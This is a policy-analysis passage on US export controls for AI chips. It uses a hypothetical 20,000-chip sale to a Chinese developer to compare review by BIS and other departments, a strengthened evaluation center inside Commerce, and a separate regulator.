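Suppose an American company applies to sell 20,000 units of a new chip to a Chinese developer. The chip scores 20,000 on BIS's measure of processing performance, just under the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review, and the center's latest tests show that Chinese models trail by eight months.

Together the chips have a processing performance of 400 million, equal to about 25,000 H100s. At a realistic rate, they could repeat the main training run for DeepSeek V4 in about 11 days, or finish a run of 10^26 operations in just under four months. The sale would be large enough to matter, but the eight-month lag does not settle whether to approve it, since the exporter could argue that China is too far behind for the sale to be dangerous, and the Defense Department could argue that China is behind because it lacks such chips.

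Under the present arrangement, Defense, Energy and State review the application. BIS may ask the center what the lag means, but no one is required to ask. Unlike the center, any of the three departments can object and appeal as far as the President. BIS keeps the application confidential, so the public would learn at most the lag, and only if officials had let the center publish it.

If the center were strengthened inside Commerce, the law would require BIS to request a written assessment from it for any sale above a set amount of computing. The center would have 30 days to respond, like the reviewing departments. It could report how uncertain the lag is, how it differs between fields, and how much a developer might gain from the additional chips. The center would have no vote, but Defense could cite the assessment in an appeal, and BIS would have to explain in writing if it disagreed with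 the assessment. The center would publish its estimate of the lag and its method without naming the buyer. BIS might approve fewer chips, or approve them in stages and have the center test the developer's next model before each delivery.

The center would need more people for this. With its present staff it could assess a few large sales a year but not routine applications, so Congress would have to set the amount fairly high. The Secretary would still supervise both offices and could approve a sale against the center's advice.

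**With a separate regulator**, the exporter would apply to that agency, whose own testers would supply the evidence. Commerce could object on behalf of the exporter, and Defense and State could object on security or foreign policy grounds. The regulator could publish its decision and reasons, leaving out trade secrets and intelligence. It would know a great deal about models, but it would need BIS's records on Chinese buyers and smuggling to understand where the chips were going.

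A bill that Sanders introduced in March would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without safety laws comparable to those it calls for in the United States, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Under that rule, officials would compare laws rather than models, so whether the lag was two months or eight would not affect their decisions.

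Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, before BIS had written the rule for them. He could do the same with this chip under the present arrangement. He could also do so under the other two, unless Congress barred any approval until the center had delivered its assessment or the regulator had ruled.
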